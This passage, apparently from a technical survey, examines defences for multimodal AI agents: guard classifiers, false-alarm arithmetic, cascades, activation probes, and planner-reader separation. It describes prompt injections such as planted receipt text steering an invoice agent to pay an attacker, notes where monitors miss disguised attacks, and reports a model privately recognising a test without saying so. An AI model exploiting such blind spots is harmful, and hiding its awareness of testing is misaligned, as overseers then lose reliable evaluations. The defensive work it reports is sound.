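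Purifying video takes too long for most uses. DiffCAP needs about 1.1 seconds per picture on one data-centre processor, so a minute of video at 30 frames per second would take 33 minutes. Even if the model receives only one frame per second, purifying those 60 frames takes 66 seconds, which is longer than the video itself.

Sampling also leaves gaps if the filter and the model receive different frames. Suppose the model receives 60 frames and the filter inspects 10 of them at random. If only one frame contains planted text, the filter misses it five times out of six, and the surgical study showed that one such frame can do harm. The filter should therefore inspect every frame the model receives, in its resized form. It must also inspect the frames in sequence, because frames that are harmless individually can show something harmful together.

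## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

An image can pass every check on its format, size and pixels and still contain a request that the product should refuse. Detecting that request requires software that interprets the image's content. Many operators use a guard model, which is usually a fairly small language model trained to classify content instead of chat.

### From content to decision

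A guard model checks content against a policy, which can be a list of forbidden categories it was trained on or rules that the operator supplies with each request. It returns a label, such as "unsafe", or a score. Ordinary software compares the score with a threshold and lets the content through, blocks it, replaces it with a standard refusal, or escalates it to a larger model or a person.

Shieldstral, which the company Mistral released in August 2026, takes its policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. According to the technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), the guard computes a value *z* for each of the two answers and converts them to a score between 0 and 1:

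$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If *z*<sub>yes</sub> is 2 and *z*<sub>no</sub> is 1, the score is 0.73, which is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the content counts as a violation. The guard needs only one pass through its network, but it gives the operator no explanation of the verdict. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) states that the guard runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

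An operator can also set two thresholds, for example to block everything that scores above 0.9 and send anything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a reviewer. The right levels depend on whether blocking harmless content or missing harmful content is the worse error. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* suggests that consumer chat products should lean towards letting harmless content through, while clinical tools and child safety systems should lean towards catching harm.

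Scores are less precise than they look. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of items that their guard had scored from 0 to 100. When the scores were at least 50 points apart, people agreed with the guard's order 97% of the time. When they were less than 5 points apart, people agreed 34% of the time, chose the opposite order 28% of the time and otherwise called a tie. Moving a threshold from 60 to 62 therefore mostly changes the outcome for cases that people disagree about.

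### Harm that exists only in combination

*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the words "I want to fly" sent with a picture of someone standing on a rooftop, which together may signal a suicide risk. To catch this, a classifier has to receive the text and picture together. If an operator screens them separately, lowering the thresholds enough to catch this case would also block ordinary rooftop photographs and talk about flying.

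Even a guard that accepts both may not have learned to combine them. In Shieldstral's training data, a picture with text counts as unsafe if either part is unsafe, so the labels don't teach the guard that two harmless parts can be harmful together. The developers of SingGuard, a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group, created such cases for both training and testing. *SingGuard* (2026) reports these results on a set of attacks that combine pictures and text:

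| Guard | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 37% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 68% | 91% |
| LLaVAShield | 98% | 59% |
| SingGuard-2B | 92% | 91% |
| SingGuard-4B | 67% | 84% |
| SingGuard-8B | 92% | 89% |

The two best SingGuard models did well on both measures, but their developers made the test in much the same way as the training data, which favours these models. The middle-sized model did far worse than the smallest, so a larger version does not necessarily do better.

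Training a guard to explain its verdicts seems to help it judge inputs that combine modalities. Zhu and colleagues trained one version of their guard on labels alone and another on labels with written reasons. On single modalities, the reasons raised scores by only 1 to 2 points. On tests that paired text with video or audio, the version trained with reasons was more accurate than the untrained model, while the version trained on labels alone was less accurate. However, writing out reasons slows the guard down.

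A classifier also needs context to judge an answer. "The one on the left" is harmless unless the user has uploaded a picture of two bottles and asked which would poison a guest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic moved from examining outputs in isolation to judging each answer together with the conversation before it, because attackers could exploit weaknesses in the earlier design.

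### Four recent guards

Most developers report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe cases caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Accuracy alone can hide a classifier's failure to detect unsafe content. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations about pictures, labelled every picture in three image-only tests as safe. Its average accuracy was still 64% because most of the pictures were safe, but its F1 score was zero.

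The table shows each developer's own F1 scores, in per cent, for the largest version of its guard.

| Guard | Parameters | Training examples | Inputs | F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard (December 2025) | 3 or 7 billion | 210,000 | Text, images, video, audio | Text 77.2; images 74.9; video 81.4; audio 65.8 |
| SingGuard (June 2026) | 2, 4 or 8 billion | About 2.5 million text, 600,000 multimodal | Text, images | Text requests 87.4; images 91.0; images with text 90.9 |
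| Shieldstral (August 2026) | 3 billion | 54.1 million, of which 4.5 million multimodal | Text, images | Text 84.9; multimodal 83.8 |
| SafeAtlas Guard (August 2026) | 2, 4 or 8 billion | 1.5 million, all with images | Text, images | Text 83.7; multimodal 79.7 |

The rows come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the guards. The meaning of "multimodal" also varies. Two of the three tests behind Shieldstral's 83.8 contain pictures without any text, so the score mainly reflects how well the guard judges pictures alone.

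OmniGuard is the only one of the four that covers sound and video, and its results on sound are uneven. It scored 87.8 on written requests read aloud by a speech generator, but only 43.7 on MuTox, a test of toxic speech. The developers generated the read-aloud speech with the same method as some of their training data, which probably raised the first score. Text read aloud is also a poor test of risks in the sound itself, such as a child's voice asking how to do something dangerous. Some of what a guard learns does carry over between modalities. When Zhu and colleagues left video out of the training data, the video score fell only from 78.9 to 76.6, and leaving out text made the guard worse at judging spoken requests.

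SingGuard and Shieldstral accept new rules at run time, so a company can change its policy without retraining them, but they do not always follow the new rules. On content that the standard policy allows but a newly added rule forbids, SingGuard in its most careful mode caught 57% of violations, compared with 38% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. Shieldstral scored 91.3 on Mistral's own test of unfamiliar policies, behind 94.1 for a much larger guard from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. The two tests are too different to compare, but SingGuard's 57% is reason enough to try out a new rule on examples before relying on it.

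### How much the developers' scores are worth

The choice of test sets can reverse a ranking. In SingGuard's multimodal tests, LLaVAShield averaged 88.4 and GuardReasoner-VL-7B averaged 64.8, but in Wang and colleagues' tests, GuardReasoner-VL-7B led by 73.6 to 68.6. The rankings differ partly because SingGuard's tests include two based on MMDS, a collection from LLaVAShield's developers, and LLaVAShield scored 99 and 97 on those.

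Wang and colleagues also set their guard's threshold separately for each test, using sample data from that test where possible. An operator has to choose one threshold for traffic from many different sources. Wang and colleagues reran ten rival multimodal guards, but not SingGuard, Shieldstral or OmniGuard, so their claim to the best overall result doesn't cover the other guards in the table.

Mistral tested OmniGuard on three image collections and reported a score of 77.6, higher than the 74.9 reported by OmniGuard's developers, so there is no sign that Mistral's testing put OmniGuard at a disadvantage. Published tables can also contain mistakes. In the results on SingGuard's benchmark, the four figures for the 4-billion-parameter model on images are identical to its figures on a multilingual text test, and they don't fit the number of unsafe images in the set.

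An outside comparison of guards would help, but the one by Artificial Analysis covers only text. The firm did it in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards compared, though the firm describes the analysis as independent.

All these scores depend on what counts as unsafe, and guards disagree about that. Wang and colleagues labelled requests and answers with three existing guards and used their frequent disagreements to build a five-level scale from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. When people later placed 600 items on the same scale, they chose the same level as the labels 52.5% of the time and were within one level 84% of the time. A guard trained on such labels can score well against them and still make different decisions from those a particular company would want.

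### Screening the answer

An input guard has to recognise every way of expressing a harmful request, whether in a picture, a recording or a combination. Screening outputs is easier because a successful jailbreak usually produces a harmful answer written in ordinary language, however the request was expressed.

In the test by Azulay and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B was the guard that flagged most of the harmful answers obtained through one kind of image attack, and it rarely flagged refusals. It is a text classifier with only 0.6 billion parameters and can't process images.

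The result is encouraging, but the researchers counted "controversial" verdicts as detections, along with "unsafe" ones. They compared harmful answers only with refusals, which are easy to tell apart, so the test doesn't show how often the guard would flag an ordinary helpful answer about medicine or chemistry. Nobody had adapted the attack to get past the guard, either. Some of the misses may not be real errors, since the judges had probably labelled some harmless answers as harmful.

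Better evidence comes from attackers who knew they faced a defence. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of attempts against Anthropic's newer system, which judges whole exchanges. No single attack got answers to all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The test was for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many questions, so an attacker may still have succeeded on some of the eight.

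An input guard can run while the main model prepares its answer, and blocking a request early avoids generating a full answer. An output guard can cause a more noticeable delay, because it may have to hold back text that the user would otherwise be reading. If an answer takes eight seconds to write and the guard checks it as a whole, the user waits eight seconds for the first word. Checking it in pieces is faster, but the user may see the first half of a harmful answer before the guard recognises it. A voice assistant has the same problem, and it can't take back what it has already said.

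Artificial Analysis calls a guard "a tax on every request". The delay it adds depends mostly on whether the guard reasons. SingGuard took 0.43 seconds per item in its fast mode and 7.28 seconds when it wrote out a check of every rule. The slower mode raised its average score on pictures with text from 90.2 to 91.0. The gain was larger on changed policies, where accuracy rose from 72% to 74%.

### Why most alarms are false

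Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. It raises

$$0.95 \times 1{,}000 = 950$$

correct alarms and

$$0.01 \times 999{,}000 = 9{,}990$$

false ones. Of the 10,940 alarms, only 950 are real, or 8.7%. The detector is not a bad one. Harmless requests are so much more common than attacks that even a small error rate on them produces most of the alarms.

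The same detector would score much higher in a typical test. If half the test cases were attacks, 99% of its alarms would be correct and its F1 score would be 97, compared with 16 on the live service. A company therefore can't predict its number of false alarms from a published F1 score. It needs the false positive rate, measured on traffic like its own, and an estimate of how many attacks to expect.

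With these numbers, automatic blocking would turn away almost 10,000 honest users to stop 950 attacks. Reviewing every alarm for one minute would take 182 hours, and reviewers who find nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve may start approving cases with little thought. A milder response, such as asking the user to confirm an action, makes false alarms less disruptive.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Suppose a classifier screens a million inputs, 1,000 of which are attacks, and a higher threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 80% of attacks. It would raise 999 false alarms and catch 800 attacks, so about 44% of alarms would be real. It would also miss 200 attacks, compared with 50 at a threshold that catches 95%. That may be acceptable for a chat product but not for a system that screens for requests for help with weapons.

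Some guards catch nearly all unsafe pictures but also flag many harmless ones. LLaVAShield caught 99% of the unsafe pictures in SingGuard's benchmark, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones. For SingGuard-8B, the figures were 96% and about 15%. The harmless pictures were deliberately sensitive, including medical and artistic images, so ordinary uploads would cause fewer false alarms, though a hospital's uploads might not.

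### Cheap checks first

A cascade screens all traffic with a low-compute detector and passes only suspicious or uncertain cases to one that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, in which a quick first check discarded most of the image.

If the cheap check costs *c*<sub>A</sub> per request, the expensive one costs *c*<sub>B</sub>, and a share *e* of requests goes on to the second, the average cost is

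$$c_A + e \cdot c_B$$

A cascade costs less than running the expensive check on every request only if the cheap check settles a larger share of requests than *c*<sub>A</sub>/*c*<sub>B</sub>, the ratio of the cheap check's cost to the expensive one's. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the same condition and warns that a cascade can later become a net loss if the traffic changes and the first stage settles fewer cases.

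*Escalate or Close* (2026) estimates the cost of screening ten million web requests a day for attacks, where each request is text of at most 1,000 characters. Screening them all would cost about $93,000 a year with one model and about $614,000 with another. Using the cheaper model on everything and the more expensive one on a tenth of the traffic would cost about $154,000 a year. Pictures or video would cost more to screen.

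A cascade can also reduce false alarms, because both stages have to flag a harmless request before the system blocks it. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the system blocks 0.05% of harmless requests. But an attack that the first stage lets through never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 90% of attacks and the second catches 95% of what it receives, the cascade catches 85.5% of attacks.

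This loss can be severe when the first stage is poorly chosen. *Escalate or Close* tested cascades whose first stage forwarded a fifth of the traffic to a second-stage model. On a type of web attack absent from the training data, the second-stage model alone caught 99% of attacks. Detection fell to 19% with a simple word-pattern model as the first stage, 79% with a small language model, and 97% with a set of rules. On recent real-world exploits, however, the same rules reduced detection from 98% to 73%.

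Images can be even harder to screen with little compute. *WebOverlay* (2026) looked for pop-ups and similar overlays in screenshots of 2,364 web pages, using a small image detector as the first stage. When the detector was set to miss no overlays, it passed 98.9% of the pages to the second stage, which saved almost no computation. Halving the number of pages passed on meant missing about a third of the overlays. The study was about web pages, not attacks, but an operator who puts a quick image filter in front of a guard model could have the same problem.

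Another design escalates cases whose score falls within a set margin of the threshold. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), widening this margin from 0.05 to 0.15 barely changed the F1 scores on four of five text tasks. On the fifth, detecting toxic language, it sent most cases to the slowest stage and raised the average time from 59 to 75 milliseconds. The cause was an unusually low threshold, so an operator who changes the threshold should recheck the margin.

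SingGuard's hybrid mode builds a cascade into a single model. The guard first answers only "safe" or "unsafe", then writes out its reasoning if its confidence is too low. Its average time of 0.67 seconds implies that it reasoned about fewer than one item in ten, yet its scores nearly matched the slow mode's. However, the guard doesn't recheck mistakes it makes confidently, and the developers warn that its confidence may be unreliable on unfamiliar content.

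Anthropic and OpenAI both run cascades on live traffic. Anthropic's uses lightweight classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activity, and sends suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that this design needs a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that judges every exchange. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, Anthropic estimates the overhead at about 1% of computing power on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. In the example of a million requests, that rate would mean about 500 false alarms instead of 9,990. If the detector still caught 95% of attacks, about two thirds of the alarms would be real.

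OpenAI has screened for biological misuse in two stages on GPT-5's thinking models. A fast classifier detects the topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning classifier in parallel with the conversation to avoid delays. The user may then receive an answer before the classifier has finished checking it. None of these production figures are broken down by modality, so they don't show whether pictures or recordings cause more false alarms than text.

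### Actions without harmful words

OpenAI screens tool calls as well as messages, which can reveal a call that contains dangerous material but is much less useful against an injected payment. If a planted instruction leads the invoice agent to send $4,800 to an attacker, the tool call contains an amount, a name and an account number, just as a payment to a real supplier would. No policy on violence, fraud or hate speech would separate the two. Screening has a similar difficulty with the false report of a healthy organ in the cancer study, because "no lesion visible" is an acceptable sentence about most scans.

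Giving the guard model the whole exchange helps only if the exchange contains evidence of the attack. A guard could notice the mismatch when a user asks the agent to email a colleague and it pays an invoice instead. But if the user asks it to pay an invoice that has the attacker's account number printed on it, the request, the picture and the payment are all consistent. The evidence of fraud is in the company's supplier records, and ordinary software that monitors the agent's actions can check the account number against them without a guard model.

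## Detecting attacks from the model's internal activity

A guard model has to interpret each file itself, and it may read a picture differently from the model it protects. An activation monitor instead uses what the protected model has already computed. Text, pictures and sound all pass through the same layers of the language model, so one detector in those layers might cover every kind of input. Earlier results are mixed. A refusal signal learned from text worked almost as well on speech, but harmful requests with pictures triggered it less often than the same requests in text.

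### A weighted sum and a threshold

A language model holds a vector for every token, and each layer changes these vectors before passing them on. Researchers call these vectors activations. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, each vector contains 2,560 numbers.

The simplest detector, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{raise an alarm if } s > \tau$$

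Here *x* is the activation vector, *w* the weights, *b* a constant and *τ* the threshold. The function *σ* converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the vector has only three numbers, (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), the weights are (2, 1, 0.5) and *b* is −1. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7. The score is therefore 0.67, which raises an alarm if *τ* is 0.5. A second input with the vector (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) has a sum of −0.3 and a score of 0.43, so it raises no alarm.

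Engineers train the probe's weights on labelled examples without changing the main model. On Gemma 3, the probe would add 2,560 multiplications per token to the roughly 4 billion the model already performs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for a language model to classify the same request.

A request has many tokens, so the probe must also combine their scores. Averaging fails on long inputs. If 200 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.999, nearly the same as for a harmless prompt. In Google's tests, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. The probe the researchers selected takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, and it missed 3%. Using the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long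 harmless prompt has more chances to produce one high score. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

Averaging could hide a planted line on a receipt in the same way, since the line might take up only 30 of the photograph's 1,560 tokens. Google's tests used only text, so they don't show how well the fix works for pictures.

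*HiddenDetect* (2025), an early detector for vision-language models, needs no training. It measures how strongly the activations at the last token of the input point towards a refusal. In a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters, harmful and harmless inputs were mixed in the early layers, began to separate by layer 10 and were furthest apart in layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, many harmful requests again had lower refusal scores than harmless ones, so detection depends heavily on which layers are used. The method also relies on the same signal as the model's own refusals, so if a picture keeps that signal weak, the model may answer and the detector may miss the attack.

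### SALLIE and its stored cases

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, replace the refusal signal with a library of known cases. Their detector, first published in April 2026, runs the input through an open vision-language model once and stops before the model generates any answer. From a range of layers, it takes the activations at the last position, which can draw on everything before it, including the picture. At each layer, it finds the *k* most similar activations among about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious reference cases. The score is the malicious share of these neighbours, averaged over the layers:

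$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{\text{malicious neighbours at layer } l}{k}$$

*L* is the set of layers. If the score reaches the threshold, SALLIE labels the input malicious. It treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as a single class.

The researchers tested it on 1,559 attacks and 1,060 harmless inputs. In the table, "full" tuning means they chose the number of neighbours, the layers, the compression of the vectors and the threshold separately for each model. "Threshold only" means they adjusted only the threshold and kept the other settings they had chosen jointly on Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5.

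| Model | Tuning | Text attacks caught | Harmless text flagged | Image attacks caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | Full | 76.8% | 6.0% | 70.7% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | Full | 65.7% | 0.5% | 100% | 10.7% |
| SmolVLM2 (2.2B) | Full | 39.9% | 0.2% | 28.2% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | Threshold only | 57.9% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Threshold only | 66.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% | 0.7% |

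SALLIE's best results on images are very good, and better than those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a general model asked to judge the same inputs. GPT-4.1 mini missed 33% of the image jailbreaks and 23% of the image injections, with almost no false alarms. On text, it missed only 7% of jailbreaks and 1% of injections, far fewer than SALLIE did.

More tuning made the false alarms on Phi-3.5 worse. The fully tuned version uses 11 neighbours at each of 8 layers, and its threshold is about 0.06, so six malicious neighbours out of 88 are enough to trigger an alarm. For images on Gemma 3, the threshold is about 0.95, so nearly all of the 187 neighbours have to be malicious. Azov and colleagues had set both thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of harmless inputs in a separate validation set, but the harmless pictures in that set all came from one collection. On pictures from three other collections, the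 false-alarm rate on Phi-3.5 was more than a hundred times the target, and in one of them SALLIE flagged 22 of 60 pictures. A company that tuned the detector on stock photographs could likewise get many false alarms when customers started to upload receipts.

Gemma 3's 70.7% also includes a complete failure on one of the two sets of image injections, which consisted of 140 pictures of text in a layout absent from the reference data. SALLIE caught all of them on Phi-3.5 but none on Gemma 3. Gemma 3's activations did contain the information needed to detect them, because a variant that averaged over all positions caught 76%. However, that variant also flagged more than 80% of harmless text inputs.

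These tests are weaker evidence about new kinds of attack than the separate data sources suggest, because the reference cases already include jailbreaks and injections in both text and images. The text injections in the test come from the same collection as some of the reference cases, although the individual examples differ. SALLIE still missed 32% of these injections on Phi-3.5. Azov and colleagues leave for future work a systematic test that would remove one source of attacks at a time from the reference data.

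The results also make it less likely that a single detector will work across input types. When the researchers plotted the activations, pictures and text fell into different regions. SALLIE applies the same method to both but needs separate settings and thresholds for each. Nobody has yet tried it on sound.

### SelfGuard and normal inputs

A library of attacks goes out of date. Jing, Guo and colleagues (November 2026) try to avoid this in *SelfGuard* by training a detector to recognize normal inputs and flag whatever deviates from them. The detector uses vectors from a separate copy of CLIP and doesn't read the protected model, so a company could also put it in front of a commercial model.

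The detector learns from 239 harmless pairs of a picture and a question. Software alters these pairs to imitate three signs of an attack: a mismatch between picture and text, a harmful concept in an innocent setting, and a misleading format. SelfGuard then gives each new input a score for each sign and combines them:

$$E = \alpha S_{\text{mismatch}} + \beta S_{\text{format}} + \gamma S_{\text{concept}}$$

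The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* come from training. An input that is slightly odd in all three ways can exceed the threshold even if no single score is high. Training requires no real attacks, but the researchers used 60 real attacks and 60 harmless inputs to set the threshold for the results that depend on one.

They report most results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing would give 0.5. SelfGuard scored between 0.977 and 0.982 on three standard collections of jailbreaks, none of which it had trained on. The smaller of two HiddenDetect versions scored between 0.577 and 0.833. On requests whose picture and text are each harmless alone but harmful together, SelfGuard scored 0.854, and the two HiddenDetect versions scored 0.657 and 0.402.

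The most revealing test checks whether a detector recognises harm or just the look of an attack. Many image jailbreaks are pictures of text, while the harmless examples in most tests are ordinary photographs and questions, so Jing and colleagues also wrote harmless requests into pictures in the same style. HiddenDetect's smaller version fell from 0.810 to 0.170, which means it usually gave the harmless picture the higher score. The larger version fell from 0.967 to 0.592. SelfGuard stayed at 0.998, but the harmless pictures all came with the same one-line instruction. If the harmful ones came with a different instruction, SelfGuard could have told the two sets apart without interpreting the pictures.

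SALLIE's evaluation has no such control. Its 140 pictures of planted text had no harmless counterparts in the same layout, so part of the perfect score on Phi-3.5 may reflect how the pictures look rather than what the text says. A detector with this flaw would flag harmless receipts in an expense assistant, since every receipt is a picture of text.

A detector's average AUROC can be well above 0.5 even when its AUROC on one type of attack is far below 0.5. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested an adapted version of GradSafe, another detector that uses a model's internals, on five types of attack against LLaVA. The adapted GradSafe averaged 0.73, but scored 1.0 on one type and 0.056 on another. The paper's own detector scored at least 0.9997 on all five.

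Even a high AUROC can go with many false alarms once an operator picks a threshold. Jing and colleagues measured how often the detectors flagged harmless but unusual inputs, with 218 examples of each kind:

| Harmless inputs | HiddenDetect, smaller | HiddenDetect, larger | SelfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and text only loosely related | 5.0% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Role-play instructions | 11.5% | 8.7% | 6.9% |
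| Alarming words in an innocent question | 44.5% | 54.1% | 18.3% |
| Long, complex or template-like questions | 29.8% | 26.6% | 20.2% |

SelfGuard did best in every row but still flagged about one in five of the long or complex questions. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such inputs, but even a much lower rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones, because harmless uploads are so much more common than attacks.

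### Monitors on live traffic

Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The published tests cover only the user's input, not the model's answers. In these tests, using a probe and sending only the 8% of requests with the least certain results to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to Flash. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

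The definition of the lowest error rate also reflects Google's priorities. In choosing thresholds, the researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, but gave a false alarm on a legitimate security question less weight than a missed attack. A company whose customers are security professionals would probably want different thresholds.

Operators have to decide whether text generation should wait for a probe's result. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes inside serving software, supports both options. If generation waits, the probe can stop a request before the next token, but any delay in the probe delays the answer. Otherwise, the probe adds no delay, but it loses data if it falls behind. For an agent that pays invoices, a probe that generation doesn't wait for could detect an attack only after the payment, so it makes sense to wait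 for the probe at least before a tool call.

The system's design goals also suggest less obvious faults. If the software mixes up data from two simultaneous requests, one customer's attack can raise another customer's score. After a software update, a probe may receive activations from the wrong layer and still produce plausible numbers. *Undercurrent* is designed to report an error in such a case, because an operator might not otherwise notice.

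A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor built for one model and one fixed policy on cyber misuse. Extending it to biological weapons would take new training data, a clear policy and new tests. The researchers hope to develop probes that accept a new policy as a written instruction, as some guard models already do.

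Anthropic is also working on tools that translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. A closer reconstruction means the description carried more information about the activation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

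Such a description could alert an operator to a problem that nobody had trained a probe to find. But training rewards only the reconstruction, not the truth or clarity of the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Running the tool on every token also takes a lot of compute, because the part that writes the description started as a copy of the model it describes.

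Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly, because models may now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey is mainly concerned with misbehaviour by the models themselves, and a monitor that detects this may not detect a planted instruction that the model takes for an ordinary request.

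### Access, updates and attackers

Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. Google and Anthropic can monitor their own models, but a company that rents access to Gemini or Claude can't add a probe. The company could run a small open model with SALLIE in front of the commercial one, though Azov and colleagues haven't tested this setup. It would then have to process every file twice, and the small model might miss faint text that the large one can read.

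How much computation a monitor adds also depends on its type. A linear probe adds almost none, but SALLIE has to search its library. For images on Gemma 3, this search took about 1 second, compared with 0.17 seconds for a pass of 1,000 tokens through the language model. Compressing the vectors would cut the search to less than 0.05 seconds with nearly the same accuracy. SelfGuard takes 0.058 seconds per input on one graphics card.

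When a company changes its model, it also has to rebuild the monitor, because each model represents the same input with different numbers. For SALLIE, this means running about 65,000 reference cases through the new model, which would take a little over three hours at Gemma 3's speed, not counting the vision encoder. Adjusting the threshold can then make a large difference. On Gemma 4, it raised the F1 score for images from 68 to 98, but SmolVLM2 did poorly however the researchers tuned it. Collecting harmless examples that resemble the company's own traffic is harder than these steps, but it matters because unrepresentative examples are a likely cause of Phi-3.5's false alarms.

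Some attacks may produce activations that look normal to a monitor. If an adversarial perturbation makes the expense assistant misread a $90 receipt as $900, the activations should resemble those for a genuine $900 receipt. A false statement that the model treats as true, such as a false notice of changed bank details, may look just as normal. The tests of SALLIE and SelfGuard cover jailbreaks and planted instructions, but not these deceptions.

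There is also little evidence of how well these detectors work against attackers who know about them. SALLIE's tests use fixed collections of attacks. SelfGuard scored at least 0.96 on images computed to jailbreak vision-language models, but those images were not also computed to fool SelfGuard, a test that Jing and colleagues leave to future work. Both detectors are built on models that anyone can download, which would help an attacker trying to evade them.

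Google's results suggest that probes may be unreliable against attackers who try to evade detection. Its selected probe missed 9% of short, plain attacks but 42% of attacks that another model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21% of the disguised attacks. Those attacks weren't tailored to the probe, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Anthropic's classifiers did better over 1,700 hours of attempts, but that result is for a whole cascade and doesn't show how much the internal probes contributed.

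## Watching and limiting what the system does in production

A detector that catches 95% of attacks still lets one in twenty through. The damage from those attacks depends on what the system can do and on whether anything stops a bad action before it takes effect.

### Permissions the model can't change

The simplest limit is a list of tools the agent may use, which ordinary software enforces outside the model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this formally as a capability monitor. The monitor blocks any request for a tool that isn't on the list. Text in a picture may cause the model to make such a request, but it can't change the list.

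Permissions can also be narrow within a tool. The expense assistant needs to add rows for the employee using it, but it doesn't need to edit old rows or add rows for anyone else.

Limiting actions is harder for agents that work from screenshots. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that "add a row" has a fixed meaning, while a click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site depending on where it lands. An agent that is allowed to click can therefore do almost anything the screen offers. A company can instead give the agent a specific tool, or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring.

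### Separating the reader from the planner

A hijacked agent can still misuse the tools it has. One remedy is to use two models. The first plans the task from the user's request and never receives untrusted material. The second reads that material but can't call tools, and its answers only fill in blanks the first model left in its plan. CaMeL, a 2025 design for text agents, works this way.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. The planner never sees the screen, so an instruction planted there can't add a step to the plan. But the planner also has to plan in advance for everything the screen might show. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches in a standard test for text agents.

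The researchers report that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance when the agent gets five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without protection, the protected agent solved 62 within five attempts and only 31 (28%) on the first. Someone would also have to recognise which of the five attempts had worked. Misleading content on the screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan, and the extra checks the researchers tried didn't reliably prevent this.

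Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, plan one action at a time instead. Software covers the parts of the screen that outsiders control, such as customer reviews and advertisements, with labelled placeholders. The main model then writes a short program for the next action, including any questions about the hidden content. An isolated model answers the questions. In symbols, the action is

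$$a = f_{\text{act}}\left(o^{T},\ f_{\text{end}}(o^{U})\right)$$

where *o<sup>T</sup>* is the trusted part of the screen and *o<sup>U</sup>* the untrusted part. The function *f*<sub>end</sub> extracts certain values from the untrusted part, and *f*<sub>act</sub> uses them to build the action. The main model has to fix both functions before the system reads any untrusted content. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a review into a product's description. The review determines which words the agent types, but not which field it types them into, even if the review contains instructions.

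A separate model locates the field on the masked screen, so a misleading advertisement can't redirect the click. The CaMeL-based agent lacks this protection, and in four of five runs hostile content made it click the wrong button even though its plan was intact.

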